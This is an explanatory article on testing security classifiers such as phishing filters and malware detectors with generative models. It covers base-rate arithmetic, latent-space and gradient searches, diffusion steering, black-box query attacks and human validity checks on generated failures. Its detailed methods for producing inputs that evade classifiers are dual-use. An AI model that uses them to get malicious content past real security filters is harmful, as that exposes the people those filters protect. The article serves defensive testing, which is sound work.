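# Testing security classifiers with generative models

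## What does it mean to test a security classifier with generated data?

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Phishing filters do this for email, malware detectors for files, intrusion detectors for network traffic, and deepfake detectors for images, video and sound. Developers build most of them with machine learning. They collect labelled examples, train a model on some of them to predict the labels, and count its mistakes on the rest. A classifier's *miss rate* is the share of harmful inputs that it passes as harmless, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags as harmful.

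Testing a security classifier with generated data means using a second model, the *generator*, to produce some or all of the test examples. The model whose mistakes the testers count is called the *classifier under test*.

### Models that sort and models that produce

A classifier is normally a discriminative model. It estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x, or learns a boundary between the classes directly. A phishing filter that returns 0.93 for a message estimates a 93% probability that the message is phishing. It does not model how phishing messages are produced, so it cannot generate new ones.

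A generative model learns the distribution of inputs. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) distinguishes between models of p(x) (inputs alone), p(x, y) (inputs with their labels), and p(x | y) (inputs of a given class). The last kind suits testers best because they can request only phishing emails, for example, so each output has an intended label.

Four families of generator do most of the work:

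- A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses an input into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the input from it; training also pushes the vectors towards a simple known distribution, so that a tester can later draw a random vector and decode it into a new input. The space of these vectors is the *latent space*. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that it is usually much smaller than the space of raw inputs, which makes it a convenient place to search.
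- A generative adversarial network (GAN), the design that *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced, trains a generator against a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real examples from the generator's output, and the generator adjusts until its output passes for real.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy examples. To produce something new, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up over many steps.
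- A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, and repeated prediction yields an email, a prompt or a program. It can also produce tables of measurements, if somebody first writes the rows out as sentences.

The classifier under test is built for a security purpose and is separate from the GAN's discriminator, although the two are easy to confuse because both are discriminative models. The discriminator classifies inputs as real or fake, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, while a phishing filter classifies emails as harmful or harmless. The discriminator may therefore accept a generated phishing email as real while the filter still quarantines it, because a flawless imitation of phishing looks like phishing. If GAN training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer tell real data from fake.

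Many security classifiers take as input a list of numbers that software computes from a file or network packet. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), for example, represents a Windows program as 2,568 numbers. The *problem space* contains the real objects, such as working programs, packets and emails, and the *feature space* contains their numerical descriptions. A generator can work in either space. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) compares generators that all work in feature space, so each output is a row of numbers, with no guarantee that any real program matches it.

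### Why real test data runs short

The usual way to test a classifier is to split the collected examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. This works well when future inputs resemble the collected ones, but in security they often don't.

Attacks are rare, to begin with. Luo, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, counted about 800,000 delivered phishing emails against 4 billion clean ones in three months of business mail from 2020 and 2021, or roughly 1 in 5,000. Other attacks are scarcer still. One task that Kanchi and colleagues took up, spotting networks that repeatedly hijack internet routes, came with 17 attack samples to train on. In a test set of that size a single miss moves the miss rate by six percentage points. (Data trouble of some kind is the norm: 32 of the 35 security papers they reviewed reported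 it.)

Attackers also change their methods, and one who does so in response to the defence is called an *adaptive attacker*. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often test early versions of their products by submitting them to public detection tools. A fixed classifier gets worse over time as attackers adapt and ordinary software changes. In *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best detector missed under 2% of the malware in held-out apps from those years. It missed 51% in apps from 2016 and 2017, and 64% in apps from 2018 to 2025, with large swings from year to year. The false-alarm rate stayed below 3% throughout, so a team that monitored only complaints about blocked apps would not have noticed the decline.

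Detectors don't always decay that fast. Joyce and colleagues trained one on a year of files and tested it on the following twelve weeks. It scored 0.997 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means the detector ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. When they swapped in 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first, the score fell to 0.57. Part of that drop comes from the measure, which falls as the malicious class gets rarer. Malicious files made up half of the ordinary test set and only about 2% of the hard one. But the detector still scored 0.90 on malware from families absent from the training data, even though that malware made up an even smaller share of its test set. So most of the drop probably comes from the files themselves, and an ordinary test set, even a recent one, can be full of attacks that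 are easy to catch.

A careless split can put samples in the training data that are newer than the test data, so the classifier learns from information it would not have had at the time. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, call this error temporal bias. They also examine spatial bias, an unrealistic ratio of malicious to harmless samples. Using 259,230 Android apps, they found that the performance of well-known detectors could drop by up to 50% once both biases were removed. Splitting by date helps only if the data covers enough time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however it is split.

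Held-back data can also share a flaw with the training data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) paired 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play first with malware from Chinese app stores, then with malware from Google Play. The same detection method missed 3.6% of the malware in the first collection and 15.4% in the second. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com. The detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, which raises its score on a test set from the first collection.

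Generated data can ease the shortage. A tester can make thousands of attacks when the archive holds only 17, and can vary one property at a time. But generated data doesn't solve drift, because the generator learned from existing samples. A large generated set can be just as out of date as a small real one.

### Three kinds of generated test

The simplest kind of test uses *varied samples*, which are many different inputs made without regard to how the classifier responds. Often each begins from a *seed*, a real input with a known label. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, started with 3,300 emails labelled phishing, spam or valid. They had a language model rewrite each email six times, using a famous and an invented organisation at each of three lengths, and told it to keep the original intent. They then gave all 23,100 emails, seeds and rewrites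 together, to two language models acting as filters. Qwen-2.5-72B did worse on the rewrites than on the seeds, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did as well or slightly better.

Grouping the results by seed shows repeated errors that overall accuracy hides. Given only the subject and body, Qwen misclassified the seed and all six rewrites in 510 of the 3,300 families, and Gemini did so in 467. Errors that persist across six rewrites are probably not due to an email's particular wording. Most of them were spam that the models called valid, a distinction on which people also disagree. In one family labelled phishing, Gemini called every version valid once it also had the sender and link details. Toth and colleagues found that the seed was an honest inquiry from a researcher, which an old public collection had mislabelled.

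Testing with generated variants assumes *label preservation*, meaning that a variant has the same correct label as its seed, so a changed prediction is an error. It also assumes that the variant is a *valid input*, one that a human expert would recognise as belonging to the classifier's domain.

A second kind of test *searches for errors*. The tester generates an input, reads the classifier's score, changes the input to make a mistake more likely, and repeats. Sinvad, one of the tools that Riccio and Tonella studied on image classifiers, does this by adding a random amount to one element of a latent vector and decoding the result. A successful search produces an *adversarial example*, an input made or altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. Older methods keep the result very close to an existing input, for instance by changing pixels imperceptibly. An *unrestricted adversarial example*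 need not be close to any existing input, and a generator can make one from scratch.

The remaining kind is the *scripted scenario*, in which the test item is a whole conversation or traffic session. The tester specifies who does what and in what order, and the generator fills in the content. This matters when no single piece is harmful, as when a filter rightly passes each of ten messages that together amount to a fraud. The tester then labels the sequence as a whole, and must decide in advance how early an alarm has to come to count as a success, since an alarm after the money has gone is of little use. For network traffic, the closest work that Kanchi and colleagues list generates sequences over time, including attack data for a car's internal network.

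### What a test can establish

A test can most easily show that a classifier fails on some input. This takes only one valid, correctly labeled input that the classifier gets wrong, no matter how the tester found it, and a search is the efficient way to find one. A search that finds no such input proves much less, because a different search might have found one.

It is harder to estimate how often failures occur, because that depends on how common each sort of input is in live use. In a generated set, the tester chooses those proportions. For example, a third of the rewritten emails in the study by Toth and colleagues run to 25 sentences or more because a third of the prompts asked for that length, and real inboxes may not have the same mix. A search for errors distorts the proportions further, since it collects errors on purpose and the number it finds depends on the effort put into it.

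A tester may also want to know which of two classifiers is better. Here the proportions matter less, provided both classifiers receive the same inputs, and difficult inputs help. Detectors with very low false-alarm rates need enormous ordinary test sets before any difference between them shows, and Joyce and colleagues recommend their small set of evasive files as a quick way to rank such detectors. Inputs that a tester searched out against one classifier give the other an unfair advantage. Developers may also have used a generator's output for *hardening* one of the classifiers, which means retraining or adjusting it to resist attacks it used to miss. A fair test then needs a *held-out generator*, one whose output played no part in the training.

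There may also be no single answer to which filter is better. Given only the subject and body, Qwen passed 1,190 phishing emails as valid and flagged 29 valid emails as phishing, while Gemini passed 33 and flagged 398. The choice between them depends on how much harm each type of error does and how much of the mail is phishing.

### A worked example

Suppose a filter with a 1% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate processes 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 990 of the malicious messages and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless messages, so just under half of its 1,989 alarms are correct.

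Many people expect a far better figure from error rates that small. The mistake is the base-rate fallacy, which *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces in intrusion detection to a paper by Stefan Axelsson from 2000. If π is the malicious share of all messages (the base rate), m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

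When π is tiny, the harmless messages are so numerous that even a small f produces as many alarms as the attacks do, or more. And π varies enormously with what one counts and where. Luo and colleagues counted phishing that had reached business accounts, often after other filters had done their work. Barracuda, an email security company, counts all malicious or unwanted mail and puts it at one message in three as of January 2026. The same filter, with the same two error rates, gives very different results:

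| Malicious share | Malicious messages per million | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 3 | 333,333 | 3,333 | 667 | 99.8% |

Now suppose that testers have a language model rewrite 500 known attacks, and the filter passes 200 of them. If the rewrites are valid and keep their labels, the filter has a real weakness, with a miss rate of 40% on attacks of this sort. It does not follow that the filter misses 400 of the 1,000 live attacks. If a share q of live attacks resembles the rewrites and the filter misses 1% of the others, the live miss rate is

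$$(1-q) \times 1\% + q \times 40\%$$

The generated test measures the 40% miss rate but not q. Estimating q requires observing real attacks, and it can change quickly. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* puts the machine-written share of reported phishing at 1–4% for a long period, then at 56% in December 2025 and 40% in January 2026. These are a vendor's own counts of emails that had already got past filters, and machine-written mail in general may not resemble the testers' rewrites. If these shares are used as values of q purely for illustration, the classifier would miss 26 of every 1,000 attacks at 4%, 166 at 40% and 228 at 56%.

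If the original 1% miss rate is accurate for all live attacks, then attacks like the rewrites make up at most 2.5% of them, because missing 40% of that 2.5% would already account for every miss. But the 1% may be too low, because security teams can count only the attacks that somebody eventually noticed, and people may not report a well-rewritten message that gets through.

The number of false alarms stays at 999 under all of these assumptions because the testers put no harmless messages into the generated set. Retuning the filter to catch the rewrites could easily increase that number.

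## How does a generator find inputs that a classifier gets wrong?

The older kind of adversarial example stays close to a real input. The attacker starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an image x′ that it labels differently, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, where r is a small limit on the change to the pixels. The limit saves a lot of work because x′ looks the same as x, so nobody has to check its correct label.

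Limiting how far an input may differ from an existing one rules out most of what real attackers do, since a new phishing email need not resemble any earlier one. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024) removed a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark, and the classifier then labelled the image as a different kind of shark. A person sees the same animal in both pictures, but the largest pixel change was 188 brightness levels out of 255, well above a common limit of 8.

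Unrestricted adversarial examples have no limit on perturbation size, so the tester relies on the generator to produce something from the right class. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines them formally. If o(x) is the label that people would give a realistic image x, and f(x) is the classifier's label, then any realistic x with o(x) ≠ f(x) qualifies. Small pixel perturbations are a special case. No program can compute o, so *SCOOTER* (2025) makes the definition testable by using labels from human annotators.

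### A search through latent space

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) presents a search method that works with a VAE, a GAN or a diffusion model. It needs only confidence scores from the classifier under test.

1. Choose a seed. With a VAE, the tester encodes a real test image whose label is known. With a GAN or a diffusion model, the tester draws a random latent vector and specifies the class, as a label or a text prompt. If the classifier already gets the decoded image wrong, the tester discards the seed.
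2. Make 25 mutated copies of the seed's latent vector z, using z′ = z + εδ. Here ε is a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and δ sets the size of the step.
3. Decode the 25 vectors into images and score each one with the fitness function given below.
4. If any score is negative, stop and return that image.
5. Otherwise keep the ten vectors with the lowest scores. If the best score is the same as in the previous round, double δ. If it has changed, reset δ to its starting value.
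6. Refill the other 15 places by crossover. Pick two of the ten survivors at random, cut both at the same point, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. Mutate the result, and clip any number that falls outside the range seen when the generator was in training.
7. Return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

The fitness function is the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class:

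$$\text{fitness}(x) = p_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} p_i(x)$$

Suppose the classifier gives the seed image 0.70 for the expected class and 0.20 for the runner-up. The fitness is the difference, 0.50. If a later image gets 0.45 against 0.48, its fitness is −0.03, so it is misclassified and the search ends. The search needs the scores because predicted labels alone don't show how close an image is to an error. An image at 0.45 against 0.40 and one at 0.70 against 0.20 are both classified correctly, but the first is much closer to an error. Because the search stops at the first negative value, it tends to return narrow errors, where the top two scores are nearly equal.

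For a filter with two classes, the fitness reduces to 2p − 1, where p is the score for the harmful class. A phishing email scored at 0.93 has a fitness of 0.86. If the filter blocks only inputs that score above a stricter threshold t, a tester would have to adapt the fitness, for instance by minimising p − t instead. With t = 0.9, an email scored at 0.85 already gets through, though 2p − 1 is still 0.70.

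The ten best vectors carry over unchanged, so once the loop is running, the best score cannot get worse. If it stalls, that suggests small moves around the current vectors no longer help, so it makes sense to double the step. Maryam and colleagues set the starting step at either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the range of latent values. With the larger starting step, the search found an error from 97–100% of seeds, though people rejected many of the images as invalid or as no longer showing the seed's class.

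The running time depends mostly on the generator. A full run generates 25 images in each of 250 rounds, or 6,250 images per seed. For ImageNet's large photographs, the GAN took about 21 milliseconds per image and the diffusion model nearly two seconds. Generating all the images for one seed, one at a time, would therefore take about two minutes with the GAN and more than three hours with the diffusion model.

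Two papers from 2026 try to use that budget better. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) drop the loop. They encode a seed image, pick an image of another class, move the seed's vector at most halfway along the straight line towards that image's vector, and decode the result. No step depends on the classifier's previous output, so the method can process images in large batches. On ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, it produced 6,284 changed predictions in 51 seconds. Mimicry, which refines each candidate repeatedly against the classifier, produced 5,429 in 198 seconds, and Sinvad produced 815 in 72 seconds. These counts probably overstate the number of errors, because an image halfway from an 8 to a 9 may look like a 9 to people too. Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as proof of an error.

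Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, count only images that people accept as valid. Using a GAN, they blend the latent vector of the expected class with that of a rival class and look for the smallest blend that changes the prediction. Before blending, they pull the vector w towards the average vector w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

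A ψ of 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images with less variety. On handwritten digits, it took 504 seeds to get 11 valid errors with ψ at 1, and 161 seeds to get 15 when ψ was lowered step by step for each seed. On small colour photographs, lowering ψ step by step barely helped (255 seeds for 13 valid errors, against 275 for 13 with ψ at 1), while a fixed ψ of 0.5 took only 118 seeds to get 16. The right setting seems to depend on the data, so a tester would have to find it by trial.

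### Following the gradient

A tester with access to the classifier's internals can do better than random mutation by using the gradient, which shows whether to increase or decrease each number in the latent vector to make a wrong answer more likely.

Song and colleagues used this in 2018 with a conditional GAN, which produces an image g(z, y) from a latent vector z and a class y. Their GAN came with an auxiliary classifier c, separate from the classifier under test. They start from a random vector z⁰ with m numbers and adjust z to make the following loss as small as possible:

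$$-\log f(y_{\text{wrong}} \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i - z_i^0| - r,\, 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

The first term is small when the classifier under test, f, gives high confidence to the wrong label the attacker chose. The second penalises any number in z that moves more than r from its starting value. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The third is small when the auxiliary classifier, c, still assigns the intended class y. But c can be wrong too, and as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, an image that c assigns to y may still look unrealistic to people. Song and colleagues therefore had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority answer.

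They first attacked two classifiers with *certified defences*, which come with a proof that no pixel change below a set size can alter the classifier's label for a given image. For handwritten digits, the proofs limited the success rate of such changes to 35.0% for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Both classifiers misclassified all of the generated digits, because the search continued until they did. People agreed with the intended digit 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, but agreement varied by digit and was only 48% and 57% for the digit 1. These results don't contradict the proofs, which cover only images close to existing ones.

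An attacker could also get past these defences by making larger pixel changes. Song and colleagues raised the limit on these changes until a standard pixel attack did about as well as theirs, then showed people each altered image beside an unaltered one. In the attacks on the first classifier, people picked out the generated digits 76.8% of the time, less often than the pixel attack's images (92.9%) but more often than they would by guessing (50%).

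### Steering a diffusion model

With a diffusion model, a tester can intervene at each denoising step. ScoreAG, the method of Kollovieh and colleagues, uses a score-based model, a form of diffusion model that estimates the *score*: the direction in which a noisy image x_t becomes more probable. ScoreAG adds a second direction, in which the classifier's error becomes more probable:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) \;+\; s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p\big(f(\hat{x}_0) = y_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

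The first part pulls the image towards its true class y, and the second pulls it towards the wrong prediction, with s setting the strength. Because the classifier was trained on clean images and would do badly on half-finished ones, ScoreAG gives it x̂₀, the model's current estimate of the finished image. To alter an existing photograph, Kollovieh and colleagues add a term that pulls x̂₀ towards that photograph.

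Altering existing photographs in this way cut the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to 0% on three datasets, as did the best pixel attack. Classifiers that developers had hardened against pixel attacks kept 68–85% accuracy under the strongest pixel attack in the comparison, but only 38–48% under ScoreAG.

Kollovieh and colleagues asked 60 people to label a sample of the images. The majority answer matched the true class for 94% of the altered photographs but only 70% of the steered images made from scratch, with 50 images in each group. People recognised 94% of the images that the generator made from scratch without steering. Part of the drop may have occurred because the researchers kept only the steered images that the classifier got wrong, which favours cases where the generator had drawn the wrong thing.

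Stronger steering produces more errors but worse images. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of quality to the component of the classifier's gradient parallel to the score, which changes how probable the image is and so pushes it away from realistic images. Its method removes that component and keeps the one at right angles, which moves between images of roughly equal probability. The paper measures quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. At high strength, the method scored 44.89, compared with 69.37 for AdvDiff, an earlier method that uses the whole gradient. At each method's best setting the scores were close (33.90 against 34.66), so the correction matters mainly for classifiers that need strong steering to fool.

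These methods all need gradients, as does *ScoreAdv* (2025), a later system of the same type. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, removed that requirement. Their method turns an existing image back into noise and then denoises it again. Along the way it estimates the gradient from the classifier's output probabilities. One of the six estimators they tried adds and subtracts small random vectors u_k and compares the results:

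$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(x+\eta u_k) - S(x-\eta u_k)\big]\,u_k$$

S is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class, η is the size of the probe and q is the number of probes. Vectors that raise S get a positive weight and those that lower it get a negative weight, so the weighted sum points roughly in a direction that increases S. With 720 queries per image, the method cut the average accuracy of eleven image classifiers to 12.1%. Chen and colleagues also tried steering the diffusion model itself towards the runner-up class. This lowered accuracy by a further 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the estimator, but it can add features of that class to the image, so some of the extra "errors" may be correct answers.

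### Training the generator on the classifier's mistakes

All the methods so far search for useful inputs to the generator without changing the generator itself. A tester can also change the generator so that ordinary sampling produces inputs that are difficult for the classifier. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) did this by adding the classifier's output for the intended class, minus its highest output for any other class, to a GAN's training loss. Maryam and colleagues later used the same margin as their fitness function.

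Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *GASTeN*, had a different aim. They wanted realistic images on which the classifier has low confidence, to show where it draws the line between two classes. They first train a GAN in the normal way and then continue with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha \cdot |C(G(z)) - 0.5|$$

where C(G(z)) is the classifier's output for a generated image and α sets the balance between realism and low confidence. The classifier has to supply gradients throughout this second stage. Cunha and colleagues got images closer to the boundary than the real ones, but some of them confused people as well. That is a drawback for anyone counting errors, because a digit halfway between a 5 and a 3 has no correct label to get wrong.

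Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2*, measured how often this works. They had GANs generate 10,000 images of 5s and 3s for each of three small classifiers and counted those with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. The original design gave about 1,600 to 2,600. A revised network gave about 4,600 to 6,800, but its images were less realistic, with FID rising from 6–12 to 21–25. Teixeira and colleagues also replaced the distance term with one based on a normal distribution:

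$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(C(G(z)) - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The variance σ² controls how quickly the loss grows as the classifier's confidence moves away from the target. With a target of 0.5 and σ² = 0.01, a confidence of 0.6 adds 0.5 to the loss and a confidence of 0.9 adds 8. The new term did not clearly raise the number of low-confidence images, so most of the gain came from the revised network. However, the term lets a tester choose a target other than 0.5, which would suit a filter with a different threshold.

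In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham train a diffusion model on images that already fool a classifier, without adding a special loss. They first ran a standard pixel attack on 60,000 handwritten digits, and it succeeded on 86.5% of them. They then trained the diffusion model on the 51,918 successful results, each with its original label. When they requested 100 new images of each digit, the classifier gave 93.6% of them a different label from the one requested. The rate was only 0.5% for a diffusion model trained on the clean digits, so the errors come from the training data and not from poor drawing in general.

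The 93.6% measures how often the classifier's answer differed from the requested digit, and no panel of people labelled the digits. The model also seems to repeat the original attack's mistakes more than it produces new kinds. For each digit, the correlation between its pattern of wrong answers and the attack's was between 0.79 and 0.98. When Beerens and colleagues mixed attacked and clean images in the training set, the share of errors rose roughly in line with the share of attacked images. This creates a risk for testers, because anyone who can tamper with a generator's training data can make it produce misleading samples without its owner noticing.

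### Access to the classifier

The methods differ in what the tester needs from the classifier, and when.

| Method | To build the generator | To make each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search (Maryam and colleagues) | Nothing | Confidence scores for up to 6,250 images |
| Single latent step (Duan and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing, though finding the errors takes predicted labels |
| Latent optimisation (Song and colleagues) | Nothing | Gradients |
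| ScoreAG (Kollovieh and colleagues) | Nothing | Gradients during sampling |
| Black-box diffusion (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing | Probabilities from 720 queries |
| GASTeN (Cunha and colleagues) | Gradients during training | Nothing |
| Deceptive diffusion (Beerens and colleagues) | Gradients, for the pixel attack | Nothing |

A company testing its own filter can use any of these. An outsider testing a commercial product may see only whether it blocked something. Some searches need only that, but they are less efficient. On ResNet50, Chen and colleagues' method beat one that used only predicted labels, even when they gave the label-only method ten times as many queries.

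The outsider can also search against a substitute classifier and hope that the target makes the same errors. Song and colleagues tested this with digits that had misled one hardened classifier and that people had confirmed as valid. Five other classifiers still got 77–95% of them right, and 63–85% when the attack also added a little pixel noise. Newer methods do better. The most effective one in a comparison by Chen and colleagues reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 17.7%, though its images were further from real ones than those from Chen and colleagues' own method (an FID of 72.0 against 59.6). Still, errors found on one classifier are mostly evidence about that classifier unless the tester has checked them on others.

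Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, where a small change to a latent vector usually makes a small change in the result. Text is harder because it consists of separate words, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. The latent search should need the least adapting, since it requires only scores and a latent space. For steering, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a text equivalent in which a classifier of harmful content guides a diffusion model that writes text. Generated programs and network traffic have to work as well as fool the classifier.

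### Measuring the distance to an error

The number of errors a search finds depends on how long it runs. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021) instead measure how far a latent vector has to move before the classifier's answer changes.

One method encodes a real image as a vector l with n numbers, then searches for the smallest change Δl that gives a different prediction for the decoded image. The search uses gradients to reduce the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The result is the length of Δl divided by √n. On this scale a typical latent vector has a length of about 1, so a result of 0.1 means that a change a tenth as long was enough to alter the prediction.

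There is one complication. Adding a change to a latent vector tends to make it longer, and the generator may never have learned to decode vectors that long. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore shrink the vector first:

$$l' = \frac{l}{\sqrt{1+a^2}} + \Delta l$$

If Δl were random noise with variance a²/(1 + a²), l′ would follow the same standard normal distribution as l. At a = 0.5, l shrinks by about 11%.

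Averaging the smallest distance over many images gives one measure of robustness. Another is the share of images whose label survives every change up to a fixed distance. Buzhinsky and colleagues compared both with the usual pixel distance, for classifiers with ordinary training and for classifiers trained on noisy images to resist pixel attacks. One task was to predict gender from a photograph of a face, and the other was to tell bedrooms from church exteriors:

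| Task and training | Accuracy on clean images | Average pixel distance | Average latent distance | Labels that survive up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 0.095 | 33.8% |
| Faces, noisy images | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 0.088 | 26.6% |
| Scenes, ordinary | 98.4% | 0.0023 | 0.098 | 44.4% |
| Scenes, noisy images | 92.8% | 0.0140 | 0.103 | 37.6% |

Training on noise multiplied the pixel distance by about four for faces and six for scenes, but the latent distance barely changed and a smaller share of labels was preserved. Across all the classifiers tested, latent robustness rose with accuracy on clean images, while the evidence for a relation between latent and pixel robustness was inconclusive. Hardening a classifier against tiny perturbations therefore may not make it more robust to realistic variation.

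A search can miss the smallest change that alters a prediction, so the true distance may be shorter than the reported one. The measure also counts any changed prediction, whether or not the new one is wrong, and a generated face has no real person behind it whose gender could show which prediction is correct. Distances are comparable only between classifiers tested with the same generator, because a distance of 0.09 may be a much larger visible change in one latent space than in another.

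## When is a generated failure a real error?

A search can report a failure that is not the classifier's fault. The generated input may be invalid, like a smear that nobody would read as a digit, or its correct label may have changed along with the prediction. For example, a search may alter an image of a 5 until it shows a 6, and the classifier is then right to label it 6. Similarly, if a language model drops the password request while rewriting a phishing email, the result is an ordinary notice that the filter should let through.

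Most classifiers have no way to reject an invalid input. Riccio and Tonella contrast them with a square-root function, which should raise an error for a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even for a photograph of a car. A heavily edited picture of a dog is still a valid input as long as people can see an animal in it, even if it doesn't look realistic.

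### Where the expected label comes from

Software testers use the term *oracle problem* for the difficulty of knowing the right answer for a new input. No automatic method solves it completely for generated inputs, because a program that could label all of them correctly would be a better classifier than the one under test. Developers would use that program instead unless it was too slow or expensive to run on live traffic.

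Testers therefore assume that a variant keeps its seed's label, or that an input made from scratch belongs to the class they requested. Even when these assumptions rarely fail, they can spoil a list of failures, because the search selects for the cases where they do. Suppose a share c of the variants have changed their correct label, and the classifier gives all of these their new label. If its error rate on the other variants is e, then

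$$\text{share of reported failures that are real} = \frac{(1-c)\,e}{(1-c)\,e + c}$$

With 1,000 variants, c at 5% and e at 2%, the tester gets 19 real errors and 50 false reports, so only 28% of the reported failures are real. If e is 10%, there are 95 real errors and the share rises to 66%. So the more accurate the classifier is, the smaller the share of its reported failures that are real. Riccio and Tonella saw something similar in an earlier experiment, in which failures were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good.

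*DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that edits test images with a language model and a diffusion model. Human assessors found that only 1 of 300 edited images no longer matched its original label. But when they looked at 100 edited images that a classifier had got wrong, they judged 82.7% valid.

### What people see in the generated images

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and ImageNet. Each tool made 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks, always starting from a 5. Each tool except DeepJanus, which edits a line drawing of the digit and could not generate pizzas, also made 20 misclassified pizza images for ImageNet. Two of the 220 assessors looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image didn't belong to the domain. The validity percentages below exclude images whose assessors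 disagreed about validity, and the label percentages are shares of the valid images.

| Tool | What it alters | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | Pizza: valid | Pizza: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, heavily | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, slightly | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
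| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | A generator's early layers | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Line drawing | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

A generated image can be valid but no longer match its original label. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's house numbers as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. That leaves roughly six real errors among 100 reported failures. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, yet just half of its house-number images kept their labels. Many of these pictures are blurry or include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may also have disagreed with some of the original labels.

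Maryam and colleagues used the same kind of survey, with 364 assessors, to check the results of their latent search. They ran it on five tasks with three types of generator and two sizes of starting step. Each run began with 100 seeds, and the table follows what was left at each stage for some of the runs:

| Task | Generator and step | Usable seeds | Misclassified | Judged valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
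| House numbers | Diffusion, large | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| House numbers | Diffusion, small | 95 | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| House numbers | GAN, large | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | GAN, large | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Small colour photographs | Diffusion, large | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Small colour photographs | GAN, large | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion, large | 87 | 87 | 82 | 46 |
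| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion, small | 73 | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN, large | 99 | 99 | 86 | 44 |

On house numbers, the diffusion model with large steps found the most misclassifications of any run but the fewest real errors, so ranking the generators by misclassifications alone would have put the worst one first. On pizzas with small steps, 65 of 71 reported failures were real. The rate of real errors depends on both the task and the generator, so a rate from one combination does not reliably predict the rate for another.

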